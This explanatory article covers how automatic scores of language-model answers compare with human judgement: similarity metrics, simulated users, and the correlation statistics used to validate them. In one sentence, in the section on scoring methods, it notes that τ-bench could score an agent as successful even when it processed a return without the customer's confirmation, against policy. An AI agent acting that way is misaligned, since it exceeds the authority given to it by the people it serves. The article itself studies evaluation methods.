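# How well automatic scores of language-model answers agree with human judgement: semantic similarity and simulated users

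## Automatic scores and the human labels they are checked against

Automatic evaluation means using a program instead of people to score a language model's answers. A language model is a system that produces text in reply to text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers rely on automatic scores to choose between versions of a model and to notice when a change has made it worse. To check whether a score is reliable enough for this, researchers compare it with human labels, which are people's recorded judgements of the same answers.

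Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is it safe to freeze cooked rice?" The developer has a reference answer, which someone wrote or approved in advance: "Cooked rice is safe to freeze if you cool it within an hour of cooking." Four models answer the question.

| Answer | Text | Does it answer the question correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes, boiled rice can go in the freezer, provided you chill it less than sixty minutes after it leaves the pan. | Yes |
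| Long answer | Yes. Rice can carry bacterial spores that survive boiling and multiply at room temperature, so spread it on a tray and cool it within an hour. Then freeze it flat in sealed bags, one portion to a bag, and reheat each portion only once, until it steams all the way through. | Yes |
| Negated answer | Cooked rice is not safe to freeze if you cool it within an hour of cooking. | No |
| Off-topic answer | Brown rice keeps its bran layer, which gives it more fibre than white rice. | No |

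Most people would agree on those yes/no marks, but a scale from 1 to 5 would bring out differences. Someone who wonders why the hour matters might give the long answer a 5, while someone in the kitchen with a hot pan might give it a 3. The rater's instructions matter too. A rater told to mark only factual errors would pass the off-topic answer, because it contains no false statement.

### Why developers replace human raters

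Human evaluation is slow and expensive. When Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the machine-translation score *BLEU* in 2002, they complained that human evaluations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes. Conversations cost more to evaluate than single sentences. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues paid 107 crowd workers about $10,000 in total to hold and rate 909 conversations with nine models. A maths tutoring conversation cost $5.33 and a document-writing one $6.50, compared with about ten cents when a second model played the user. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues found that non-experts needed about five hours to grade 47 essays. A language model graded them at least as accurately for less than a thousandth of the time and money, though that figure is a rough estimate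 from a pilot with three graders per task.

Automatic scores are also attractive because they can be repeated. A developer can rarely bring back the same group of people, so ratings from one round are hard to compare with ratings from the next. Some automatic scores are more repeatable than others. A program that counts words returns the same number every time, whereas Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists variation between runs among the weaknesses of grading by a language model.

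The oldest kind of automatic score measures word overlap, the share of words and short phrases that an answer has in common with the reference answer. It takes almost no compute but fails badly on the rice example, where the negated answer contains every word of the reference and the paraphrase shares only "rice", "you" and "it".

A semantic similarity score measures how close two texts are in meaning. Programs usually compute it from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts so that similar meanings lie close together. "Chill" then counts as a near match for "cool", and the paraphrase regains much of the score it lost. This does not guarantee that a single "not" will move the negated answer far enough away.

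A large language model (LLM) judge grades an answer as an outside assessor. It reads the question, the answer, written instructions and sometimes a reference answer, then gives the answer a score or chooses between two answers.

A simulated user is a language model that a developer instructs or trains to write the user's side of a conversation, so that the assistant has to handle follow-up questions, vague requests and changes of mind. Afterwards, either the simulator or a separate model rates the assistant from the user's point of view. Developers also combine simulated users with LLM judges. According to *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), developers of customer-service systems usually have simulated customers talk to each candidate system and an LLM judge score the transcripts for a few cents each, then advance the candidate with the higher score.

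These methods arrived over about two decades. BLEU assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and its designers meant it to match human judgement only on average over a whole set of texts. In 2004, ROUGE extended word counting to summaries. From 2008, the translation conference WMT systematically tested such scores against human judgements (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026, *LLM as a Meta-Judge*). BERTScore, which compares embeddings, and COMET, which its developers trained on human ratings, followed around 2020. LLM judges spread from 2023. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against people. Work on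 conversations goes back at least to PARADISE, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems by user satisfaction. Language models later made it easy to simulate whole conversations.

### Who labels, and in what form

The simplest label is a yes/no mark. For *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants among several speakers, people marked each response pass or fail on two to four specific requirements. A rating puts the answer on a scale. Users in SimulatorArena rated the assistant from 1 to 10 after each conversation, and could also give single replies a thumbs up or down during it. A pairwise preference records which of two answers a person likes better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 such pairs. Four people judged each pair; they could choose a tie, and otherwise marked their preference as slight or significant.

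Researchers often convert one form of label into another. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts a rating of 4 or 5 as satisfied and anything lower as dissatisfied. This is convenient but loses information, since a long rice answer rated 3 and a negated one rated 1 both count as dissatisfied.

Only the person who held a conversation knows what they wanted from it. *SimulatorArena* has labels from these people, but many studies use outside annotators, who read a finished transcript and try to judge it as the user would. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such ratings are in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* They had 124 crowd workers rate 200 conversations about film recommendations on 18 qualities, with about five raters per conversation. Reliability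 here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations. For a single rater, it was 0.30 for accuracy and for satisfaction, and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging the five or so raters raised those figures to 0.69 and 0.41. Much of the unreliability arose because some raters were consistently stricter than others. Ratings of many supposedly separate qualities also rose and fell together, as if raters had formed one overall impression and applied it to every quality.

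Even when raters are careful, their ratings can depend on whether they took part in the conversation. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a computer for simulated users, two people rated 990 results without seeing the user's full request. They agreed more with an LLM judge that also rated from outside the conversation than with the simulated user, which had the full request. Yet the simulated user's ratings better separated successful results from failed ones. Outside annotators may therefore agree more with an automatic judge partly because both lack the same information.

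Some answers need an expert to grade them. Dev and colleagues used 48 answers on laboratory biology that three biologists with doctorates had graded. When people with no more than introductory college biology graded the same answers using the same instructions, their grades differed from the experts' average by 19% of the scale.

### Human–human agreement

Two people who label the same answer will sometimes disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as a lapse of attention or an unclear instruction, from signal, which is disagreement that comes from the raters' own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce noise but cannot remove differences in what raters prefer.

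Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. In samples of these cases, they traced most of the disagreement to taste or to an ambiguous request. Length was the most frequent cause, present in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in the answers were present in 14% and 24%, respectively. *GrowLoop* (2026) gives an example in which neither annotator is wrong. A user is thrilled about a new flat, and the chatbot raises practical concerns. One annotator thought this dampened the mood, while the other found it considerate because it might prevent a decision the user would regret.

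Real users differ at least as much. When two people in *SimulatorArena* worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings in 85.3% of cases, and in 35.3% only one of them reached the right answer. Part of this variation comes from each person having a different conversation rather than from disagreement about quality.

Human–human agreement measures how much people agree with each other on the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Two raters who each mark 90% of answers correct at random will still agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

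How much annotators agree depends on the question. In *MEDAL* (2025), a study of chatbot conversations in several languages, annotators agreed more than 95% of the time on whether a chatbot had said something false or unsafe, but just over 74% of the time on whether it had been repetitive. Agreement on overall preference can be far weaker. Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

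Automatic scores are therefore judged against how often people agree with each other. If two careful people give the same mark to 80 answers out of 100, no score can match both of them on all 100, and a score that matches each of them about 80 times performs like another human rater. In *MSI-Bench*, the LLM judge agreed with people on 82.6% of marks (kappa 0.63), and people agreed with each other on 79.3% (kappa 0.56). However, the annotators had seen the judge's written evidence before they marked, which may have pulled them towards its verdict.

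Agreement with human labels also depends on how many raters are averaged. An average over five people is steadier than any one person's rating, so a score can agree with the average more closely than two individuals agree with each other. This does not show that the score is better than a person's judgement. Müller and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge tuned to match single annotators is probably learning their noise.

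Developers can raise agreement by choosing their questions. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. That is sound advice for testing whether software works or a refund went through, but it excludes questions whose right answer depends on who is asking.

### Correctness, usefulness and likeness

People can also agree closely on labels that measure the wrong thing. A label may record whether an answer is correct, whether it is useful to a particular user, or how much it resembles the reference answer. These can differ, as in the rice example, where the long answer is correct and useful to some people but not much like the reference, and the negated answer is false despite being very like it.

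Bodhwani and colleagues measured the gap between satisfaction and correctness in simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, where a largely automatic check shows whether the customer's task was completed. Three people rated 150 transcripts for satisfaction. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 (1 is perfect, 0 is none), and two LLM judges agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, which is the usual standard for accepting a judge. But the customer's task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfying rating did not help predict whether the task was completed.

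Those raters were outsiders reading simulated exchanges, but real users often missed failures too. Students who need a tutor are badly placed to spot the tutor's mistakes, and in *SimulatorArena*, 38.7% of the tutoring conversations that users rated 8 or higher out of 10 were incorrect.

How useful an answer is depends on the user, and general-purpose judges assess this poorly. Wang, Guo and colleagues compared automatic ratings with the satisfaction scores that 90 users gave to 6,474 replies in their own conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. LLM judges without information about the user reached correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21. A judge with a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences reached 0.36, which is still low. Usefulness can also depend on the whole exchange. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) compared four models on five tasks,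 including crosswords and summarising, and found that the model that scored better on its own was not always better to work with.

Likeness is the easiest of the three to compute, but it can be a poor guide to quality even when the answer is excellent. On BLEU's scale from 0 to 1, the same human translation scored 0.26 against two reference translations and 0.35 against four, because the extra references gave its wording more chances to match. A semantic similarity score penalises differences in wording less, but it still measures likeness. It will agree with correctness labels only to the extent that wrong answers tend to look different from the reference, and the negated rice answer differs by only one word.

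## How similarity scores and simulated-user scores are computed

### From text to cosine similarity

Semantic similarity scores use embeddings from a language model such as BERT, which splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "cool" has a different embedding in "cool it within an hour" than in "a cool jacket".

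Programs usually average the lists of an answer's tokens to get a single list for the whole answer. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) showed that this works badly with the original BERT. On seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, scores from the averaged embeddings had a mean correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, below the 0.61 of an older method that gives each word one fixed list. Reimers and Gurevych then trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs. Two identical copies of the network each embedded one sentence of a pair, and a small classifier used both embeddings to predict whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. After this training the correlation rose to 0.75.

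The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For *a* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = (0.8, 0.6), the numerator is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and both lengths are 1, so the cosine similarity is 0.96. Two embeddings score 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

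Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *SEMSCORE*, applied this recipe to chatbot answers. The model all-mpnet-base-v2, trained on a billion sentence pairs, embeds the whole answer and the whole reference separately, and their score, SemScore, is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is meant for answers like the rice paraphrase. In one of their examples, an answer that a person gave the top rating scored only 6.57 out of 100 on BLEU. SemScore followed human rankings of models more closely than the other scores they tried.

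Two sentences that contradict each other usually share a subject and most of their words, which tends to make their embeddings similar. Aynetdinov and Akbik's interpretation of a negative SemScore as a sign of opposite meaning is therefore doubtful. The score depends on the embedding model, so they advise anyone who reports a SemScore to name the model used.

The drawback of embedding each text separately is that the model must compress an answer into one list of numbers without reference to the text it will be compared with. Reimers and Gurevych measured the effect on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. On a topic absent from training, separate embeddings scored about 7 points lower (on a correlation scale of 0 to 100) than a version of BERT that processed both arguments together.

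### Matching token by token

BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, skips the averaging and compares individual tokens. The program computes the cosine similarity between every token of the answer and every token of the reference, then pairs each token with its closest match on the other side. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the reference has two:

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Best match |
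|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Answer token 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer token 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Best match** | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

Precision is the average best match of the answer's tokens, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70. Recall is the average best match of the reference's tokens, (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. The final score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × 0.70 × 0.85 / (0.70 + 0.85) ≈ 0.77

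Answer token 3 has no good counterpart in the reference, so, like other extra material, it lowers precision but doesn't change recall. Recall falls when the answer omits material that is in the reference.

An optional weighting makes rare tokens count for more. The weight of a token is −log(*s*), where *s* is the share of reference answers that contain it. A token in one reference out of a hundred gets a weight of 4.6, while a token in half of them gets 0.7. This suits names and technical terms. However, "not" is a common word, so the weighting tends to reduce its effect even though it can reverse an answer's meaning.

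Raw BERTScores are also hard to interpret, because in practice they fall within a narrow band. To spread them out, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues scored a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences and used the average, *b*, as the zero point of a new scale. The rescaled score is (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), which keeps the answers in the same order. If *b* were 0.85, a raw score of 0.88 would become 0.2 and a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.8.

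*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) turns scores into verdicts by setting a threshold and counting every answer that scores at or above it as correct.

### Scores trained on human ratings

SemScore and BERTScore apply a fixed formula to embeddings. Developers of learned scores instead collect human ratings and train a network to predict them.

In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained a BERT network to predict a human rating from the reference and the candidate text together. They had only a few thousand ratings for some tasks, so they first trained the network on 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia passages. They made these by using BERT to fill in blanked-out words, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random. For each pair of original and altered passages, the network learned to predict nine automatic signals, including the BLEU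 score, the BERTScore and whether one passage contradicted the other. They then trained it on human ratings.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) scores a translation using both the original text and a reference translation. One version embeds all three texts, calculates how the embeddings differ, and feeds the result to a network that predicts a human quality score. Another version learns from pairs of translations in which people preferred one. It is trained to place the preferred translation's embedding closer to those of the original and the reference than the other translation's embedding is, by at least a set margin.

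A learned score can reflect what raters care about, including errors that barely change an embedding, but its accuracy depends on new texts resembling those it was trained on. Sellam and colleagues warn that a score trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019, because the newer systems are better and make different errors.

### What these scores take for granted

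Any score that uses a reference answer depends on the reference being right. If the rice reference contained "within a day" by mistake, an answer that repeated the error would score close to 1 and a correct answer would score lower. Aynetdinov and Akbik therefore ask for references that a person has written or at least checked.

The reference must also cover the range of good answers. Datasets of chatbot instructions usually have one reference per question. That may be enough for "What is the boiling point of ethanol?", but not for "Suggest a name for my boat", because almost every good answer will differ from the reference.

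SemScore and BERTScore also rely on the assumption that an answer closer in meaning to the reference is better. Neither takes the question as input, so neither can score an answer higher for a helpful point that the reference lacks. BLEURT and COMET instead rely on the assumption that raters would penalise the same things in new texts as they did in past ones.

### How a simulated conversation runs

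A simulated user removes the need for a reference answer, though the developer has to write a description of the user instead. Dou and colleagues divide the work among a simulator, which writes the user's messages, an assistant, which is the model under test, and a rater, which produces the score. For the rice question, the process could go like this:

1. The developer writes a hidden brief for the simulator, with a goal and a profile: "You have cooked too much rice and want to freeze half. The pan came off the heat twenty minutes ago. You know little about food safety and like short answers."
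2. The simulator writes a first message, such as "can i freeze cooked rice".
3. The assistant replies. It has received the message but not the brief.
4. The simulator reads the reply, checks it against the brief and writes the next message. If the assistant asked how long the rice had been standing, the simulator says twenty minutes.
5. The assistant and the simulator continue in turn until the simulator outputs a stop signal or the conversation reaches a maximum length.
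6. The rater scores the conversation or its result.

The brief can be much more detailed. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, one simulated shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and she says little. Briefs in the successor, τ²-bench, include facts that the user does not know and instructions about manner, such as "you are a mysterious person and do not want to reveal much". *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gave τ²-bench tasks to real people, keeping the goals and constraints but dropping the prescribed moods, since people have moods of their own.

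In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built their briefs from real sessions in which people made web apps, games and other products with an AI agent. They extracted each person's intended product, constraints, preferences, manner and conditions for stopping. The simulation opens with that person's actual first message, and the simulator can inspect the files the new agent produces. A conversation can have at most 30 user messages.

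The simulator needs information that the assistant lacks. Otherwise, as Dou and colleagues point out, the assistant could finish the task without involving the user. In the rice example, the developer can see whether the assistant asks about timing because the assistant isn't told about the twenty minutes. If it asks, it can tell the user that forty minutes remain, which is more useful than the general rule.

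A simulated user's behaviour also depends on how much hidden information it is given. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a simulator with no goal is impossible to steer towards a task, while one given every detail tends to copy the wording of its instructions. They settled on a short statement of the overall goal, which leaves the wording to the simulator but gives the developer less control over which facts come up.

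### Four ways to get a score

A developer can have a separate rater read the transcript. In Dou and colleagues' set-up, a language model either scores each conversation from 1 to 10, using the same criteria that human users received, or scores the finished document. Because the rater is separate, researchers can test it by itself on conversations with real users. If it does well on those but poorly on simulated conversations, the problem is probably the simulator.

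*IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one model both to simulate the user and to score the assistant. The model asks the assistant questions until it can answer a multiple-choice problem, then receives a new prompt and rates the assistant's fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5. The developer can assign the model a persona, such as someone who wants only critical information, which changes both its questions and its rating criteria. But the rating prompt also includes an instruction to act as a "precise evaluator", which makes the model somewhat less like a user and more like an LLM judge.

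Zhou and colleagues compute a score from the simulated user's reactions. A judge model labels each user message after the first as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the agent's work. The satisfaction total is the number of acceptances and stops minus the number of corrections and rejections. To compare agents, they divide this total by the number of labelled reactions and stops. If a user makes one correction, accepts the result and then stops, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and dividing by 3 gives 0.33. A stop adds 1 to the total whether the user was satisfied or gave up, so a bad agent can score too high if the simulated user gives up without complaining.

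The simulator can also rate each turn instead of waiting until the end. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to write an evaluation before every new message, which the assistant never receives. The evaluation contains a first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and, unless the reaction is neutral, a few words of feedback. The simulator was designed this way because users often keep their opinions to themselves. In the training conversations, about 85% of user reactions were neutral and barely 1% were praise. The thoughts may mention only what a user could notice, such as a missing part of the answer, and not errors that would take an expert to find. One weakness is that another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro,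 wrote the training evaluations from the transcripts, so the simulator learned from guesses about what users thought.

When a task changes something a program can inspect, the developer can check the outcome without relying on opinions. τ-bench does this by comparing the shop's or airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for required text. For the shopper above, the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle, and the agent must have mentioned "54.04" and "41.64", the two possible savings. The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, the text check looks for exact strings, so an agent that rounded the savings to whole dollars would fail.

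Because outcome checks are easy to repeat, Yao and colleagues can report a stricter measure, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. An agent with six successes in eight attempts has a 75% success rate, but its estimated chance of succeeding in both of two attempts is 15/28, or about 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its estimated chance of completing a task in all of eight attempts was about 25%.

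An outcome check can miss bad conduct along the way. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still score 1. The check is also a poor measure of how the customer felt. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) put 451 people in the simulator's place and found that τ-bench's score was largely unrelated to the quality they perceived.

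Finally, a developer can grade the simulated user's own answer. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) give the simulator a multiple-choice question and ask it to write a first message to the assistant. After each reply, they ask it to choose a final answer or, if the conversation has not yet settled the question, to write another message. They check the final answer against the answer key and average the results over ten conversations per question. This average estimates how often a person using the assistant would get the question right.

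A user working with the assistant can have very different accuracy from the assistant alone. When Chang and colleagues had real people do the task, in only 34% of conversations did the person simply copy the question, receive an answer and submit it. People left out details, asked about something slightly different or overruled the assistant. A simulator has to reproduce these mistakes for its scores to be useful. GPT-4o without extra training did not, and far more questions had perfect accuracy with it than with real users.

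### Prompted, profile-conditioned and fine-tuned simulators

The simplest simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user. Developers can set one up in minutes for almost any task, and some ask it to reason before each message. But its training has made it helpful, thorough and polite, and many users are none of these. In Dou and colleagues' tutoring task, prompted simulators wrote almost 90 words per message, compared with about 16 for real students. Naous, Laban and colleagues add that such simulators cooperate too readily and rarely end a conversation.

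A profile-conditioned simulator is also a prompted model, but its prompt describes a particular person. Dou and colleagues extracted profiles from real conversations. For tutoring, a profile lists the concepts that a problem requires and whether the student knows each one well, partly understands it, struggles with it or has not met it. For writing, it lists preferences such as tone and formality. Both kinds can also describe how the person writes and interacts, such as whether they use proper mathematical notation or ask for clarification. To find useful attributes, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare real conversations with simulated ones and name the differences. Profiles shortened the tutoring messages to about 24 words and improved agreement with human ratings. But as they added more information to the profiles, the simulator matched fewer of the listed interaction habits.

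A fine-tuned simulator learns from real users' messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues used 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. A conversation with *K* user messages gives *K* + 1 training examples, because the model also learns to output a stop signal after the assistant's last reply. Starting from a model without assistant training gave better results, presumably because it had less assistant behaviour to unlearn. The finished simulator, UserLM-8b, varied its opening messages about as much as real users do and stayed in its role better than prompted models did. However, such a model imitates the people in its training data, in this case English-speaking ChatGPT users, who may differ from a developer's own customers.

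The choice of simulator can change the assistant's score considerably. On coding and maths problems, GPT-4o succeeded in 74.6% of conversations with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous, Laban and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic because UserLM-8b writes more like a person. That is plausible, but similar writing doesn't show that GPT-4o would succeed at the same rate with real users.

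Some developers check the simulator as well as the assistant. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a separate model audits whether each simulated user kept to its persona and permitted facts, and 95.7% of conversations pass on average. But an audit can only find the faults it covers. Zhou and colleagues deliberately built ten faults into simulators, such as approving broken work, stopping too early, revealing every requirement at the start and favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of checks each detected only five or six.

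### The two methods on the rice answers

The table below applies both methods to the four answers about freezing rice, with the impatient cook from the brief above as the simulated user. The entries are likely results of these procedures, not measured ones.

| Answer | Similarity to the reference | Simulated user's response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | High, with a small loss for different wording | Accepts the answer and stops |
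| Long answer | Lower, because most of its 51 words have no counterpart in the 15-word reference | Should be annoyed by the length, but a prompted simulator may praise it |
| Negated answer | Probably the highest of the four | May say thanks and throw the rice away |
| Off-topic answer | The lowest, though still helped by the shared subject of rice | Asks again, which gives the assistant a second chance |

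Similarity scores handle the negated answer worst. If the 15 words it shares with the reference matched perfectly and "not" had a similarity of 0.4 to its nearest counterpart, BERTScore's precision would be 15.4 / 16 = 0.96, its recall would be 1 and its F1 would be 0.98. The real scores would be somewhat lower, because "not" also changes the embeddings of the words around it. But if the negated answer still scored above the paraphrase, no threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the negated answer. A learned score might do better if its training data included enough contradictions.

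With a simulated user, the negated answer's score depends on how the developer obtains it. A rater with food-safety knowledge would mark the transcript down. A simulator that rates each turn might give a 5, because the reply is short and clear and the cook described in the brief couldn't spot the error. If the developer asks the simulator at the end whether the rice can go in the freezer, it will answer no, which is wrong according to the answer key. An outcome check would need a result to inspect, such as whether the rice ends up in the freezer or the bin in a simulated kitchen.

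The simulator can also go wrong by being better informed than the user it represents. Its underlying model was probably trained on a good deal of text about storing rice, so it may object to the negated answer when a real novice would have believed it. The assistant would then correct itself, whereas the novice would be left with the wrong answer. The score may also be too high in the case of the off-topic answer. If the assistant answers properly when asked again, the whole conversation may score well even though the first reply was useless and a real user in the middle of cooking might have left before the second.

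## What a correlation with human labels does and does not show

Researchers check a similarity score or a simulated-user rating by having people label some of the same answers, then computing the correlation between the scores and the labels. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. To calculate the usual measure, Pearson's *r*, they subtract the average score from each answer's score and the average label from its label, then multiply the two differences. The average of these products is the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the scores and the labels, which measure how spread out each set is, gives *r*.

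### The point-biserial correlation

Many human labels are yes/no marks, which researchers code as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. Pearson's *r* then takes a simpler form, the point-biserial correlation:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*pq*)

*M*₁ is the average score of the acceptable answers, *M*₀ is the average score of the unacceptable ones, and *s* is the standard deviation of all the scores. The share of acceptable answers is *p*, and *q* is 1 − *p*.

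The formula follows from the fact that the covariance is also the average of score × label, minus the average score × the average label. Score × label is just the score for an acceptable answer and 0 for an unacceptable one, so its average is *pM*₁. The average score is *pM*₁ + *qM*₀, and the average label is *p*. Therefore:

covariance = *pM*₁ − *p*(*pM*₁ + *qM*₀) = *pq*(*M*₁ − *M*₀)

The standard deviation of the labels is √(*pq*), and dividing the covariance by *s* × √(*pq*) gives the point-biserial formula. Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026), in *smartcor*, prove that the point-biserial coefficient equals Pearson's *r* for any distribution of scores, provided that the scores vary and both labels occur. Any program that computes Pearson's *r* can therefore be used to compute the point-biserial coefficient.

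Suppose people have marked ten answers that also have similarity scores:

| Human label | Similarity scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Unacceptable | 0.90, 0.78, 0.66, 0.50 | 0.71 |

The standard deviation of all ten scores is about 0.130, so *r* = 0.09 / 0.130 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.34. (Some programs calculate *s* by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. Putting that value into the formula gives 0.32, which is slightly too low.)

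We can also pair each acceptable answer in the same data with each unacceptable one. The acceptable answer has the higher score in 16 of the 24 pairs, or 67%, whereas a score unrelated to the labels would average 50%. Statisticians call this share the area under the curve (AUC). Most of the failures come from the unacceptable answer that scored 0.90, which outscored five of the six acceptable ones. An answer that negates a correct one could easily score that high.

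Ten answers are far too few to show how well the score agrees with human labels. The approximate 95% confidence interval for this *r* runs from −0.37 to 0.80, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or even negative.

### The share of good answers

The term √(*pq*) makes *r* depend on how many of the answers are acceptable. It is largest, at 0.5, when half of them are, and falls to 0.3 at 90% and 0.22 at 95%. If *d* is the gap between the two group means, measured in standard deviations within a group, and both groups are equally spread out, then:

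*r* = *d*√(*pq*) / √(1 + *d*²*pq*)

With *d* = 1 and normally distributed scores, the results are:

| Share of acceptable answers | *r* | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 76% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 76% |
| 95% | 0.21 | 76% |

The score separates good answers from bad ones equally well in all three rows. A developer whose model improves from 50% to 95% acceptable answers could therefore see the correlation fall by half and wrongly conclude that the score had stopped working. Comparing point-biserial correlations from datasets with different shares of good answers is risky for the same reason.

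Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, showed how large this effect can be in practice. They used risk assessments of 60,415 Canadian offenders, in which officers answered 109 yes/no items and then gave an overall rating of low, moderate or high risk. Three of the items had almost the same AUC but very different correlations with the overall rating:

| Item | Share of "yes" | *r* | AUC |
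|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier offence against a disabled or infirm victim | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Any earlier offence | 83% | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Earlier violent offence | 50% | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Across all 109 items, *r* tended to be smaller in size the further the share of "yes" answers was from 50% (a correlation of −0.81). The same correlation for AUC was −0.19. Babchishin and Helmus therefore recommend AUC, *d* or an adjusted correlation in most cases where one variable is yes/no.

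Rules of thumb for a "large" effect, such as a *d* of 0.80, have the same problem. McGrath and Meyer, in *When effect sizes disagree*, note that *r* and *d* can lead to different conclusions because only *r* is sensitive to the group sizes. According to their table, as reproduced on the CBU statistics Wiki, the equivalent benchmark for *d* is 1.84 when one group makes up 95% of the cases and 4.02 at 99%.

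But AUC doesn't account for how common bad answers are, which matters to a developer who wants to find them. With 1,000 answers and *d* = 1, a developer could flag every answer that scores below the average for bad answers. If 500 answers are bad, this flags 250 of them along with about 79 good ones, so 76% of the flagged answers are bad. If only 50 are bad, it flags 25 of them along with about 151 good ones, so 14% of the flagged answers are bad. The low *r* when bad answers are rare reflects this difficulty. AUC is better for comparing scores across datasets, while *r* is a better guide to how useful a score is on a particular mix of answers.

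### Yes/no labels cut from a scale

Some yes/no labels record an either/or fact, such as whether a refund went through. Others come from splitting a rating scale in two, as when researchers count ratings of 4 or 5 as satisfied and the rest as dissatisfied. In the second case, even an excellent automatic score cannot reach a correlation of 1, because it still varies among answers with the same label.

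If quality follows a normal distribution and the score tracks it perfectly, the highest possible point-biserial correlation is:

ceiling = height of the normal curve at the cut / √(*pq*)

The highest possible correlation is 0.399 / 0.5 ≈ 0.80 if the cut is at the median, 0.58 if 90% of answers pass, and 0.47 if 95% pass. A correlation of 0.40 is half of the maximum with a median cut, but most of it when 95% of answers pass.

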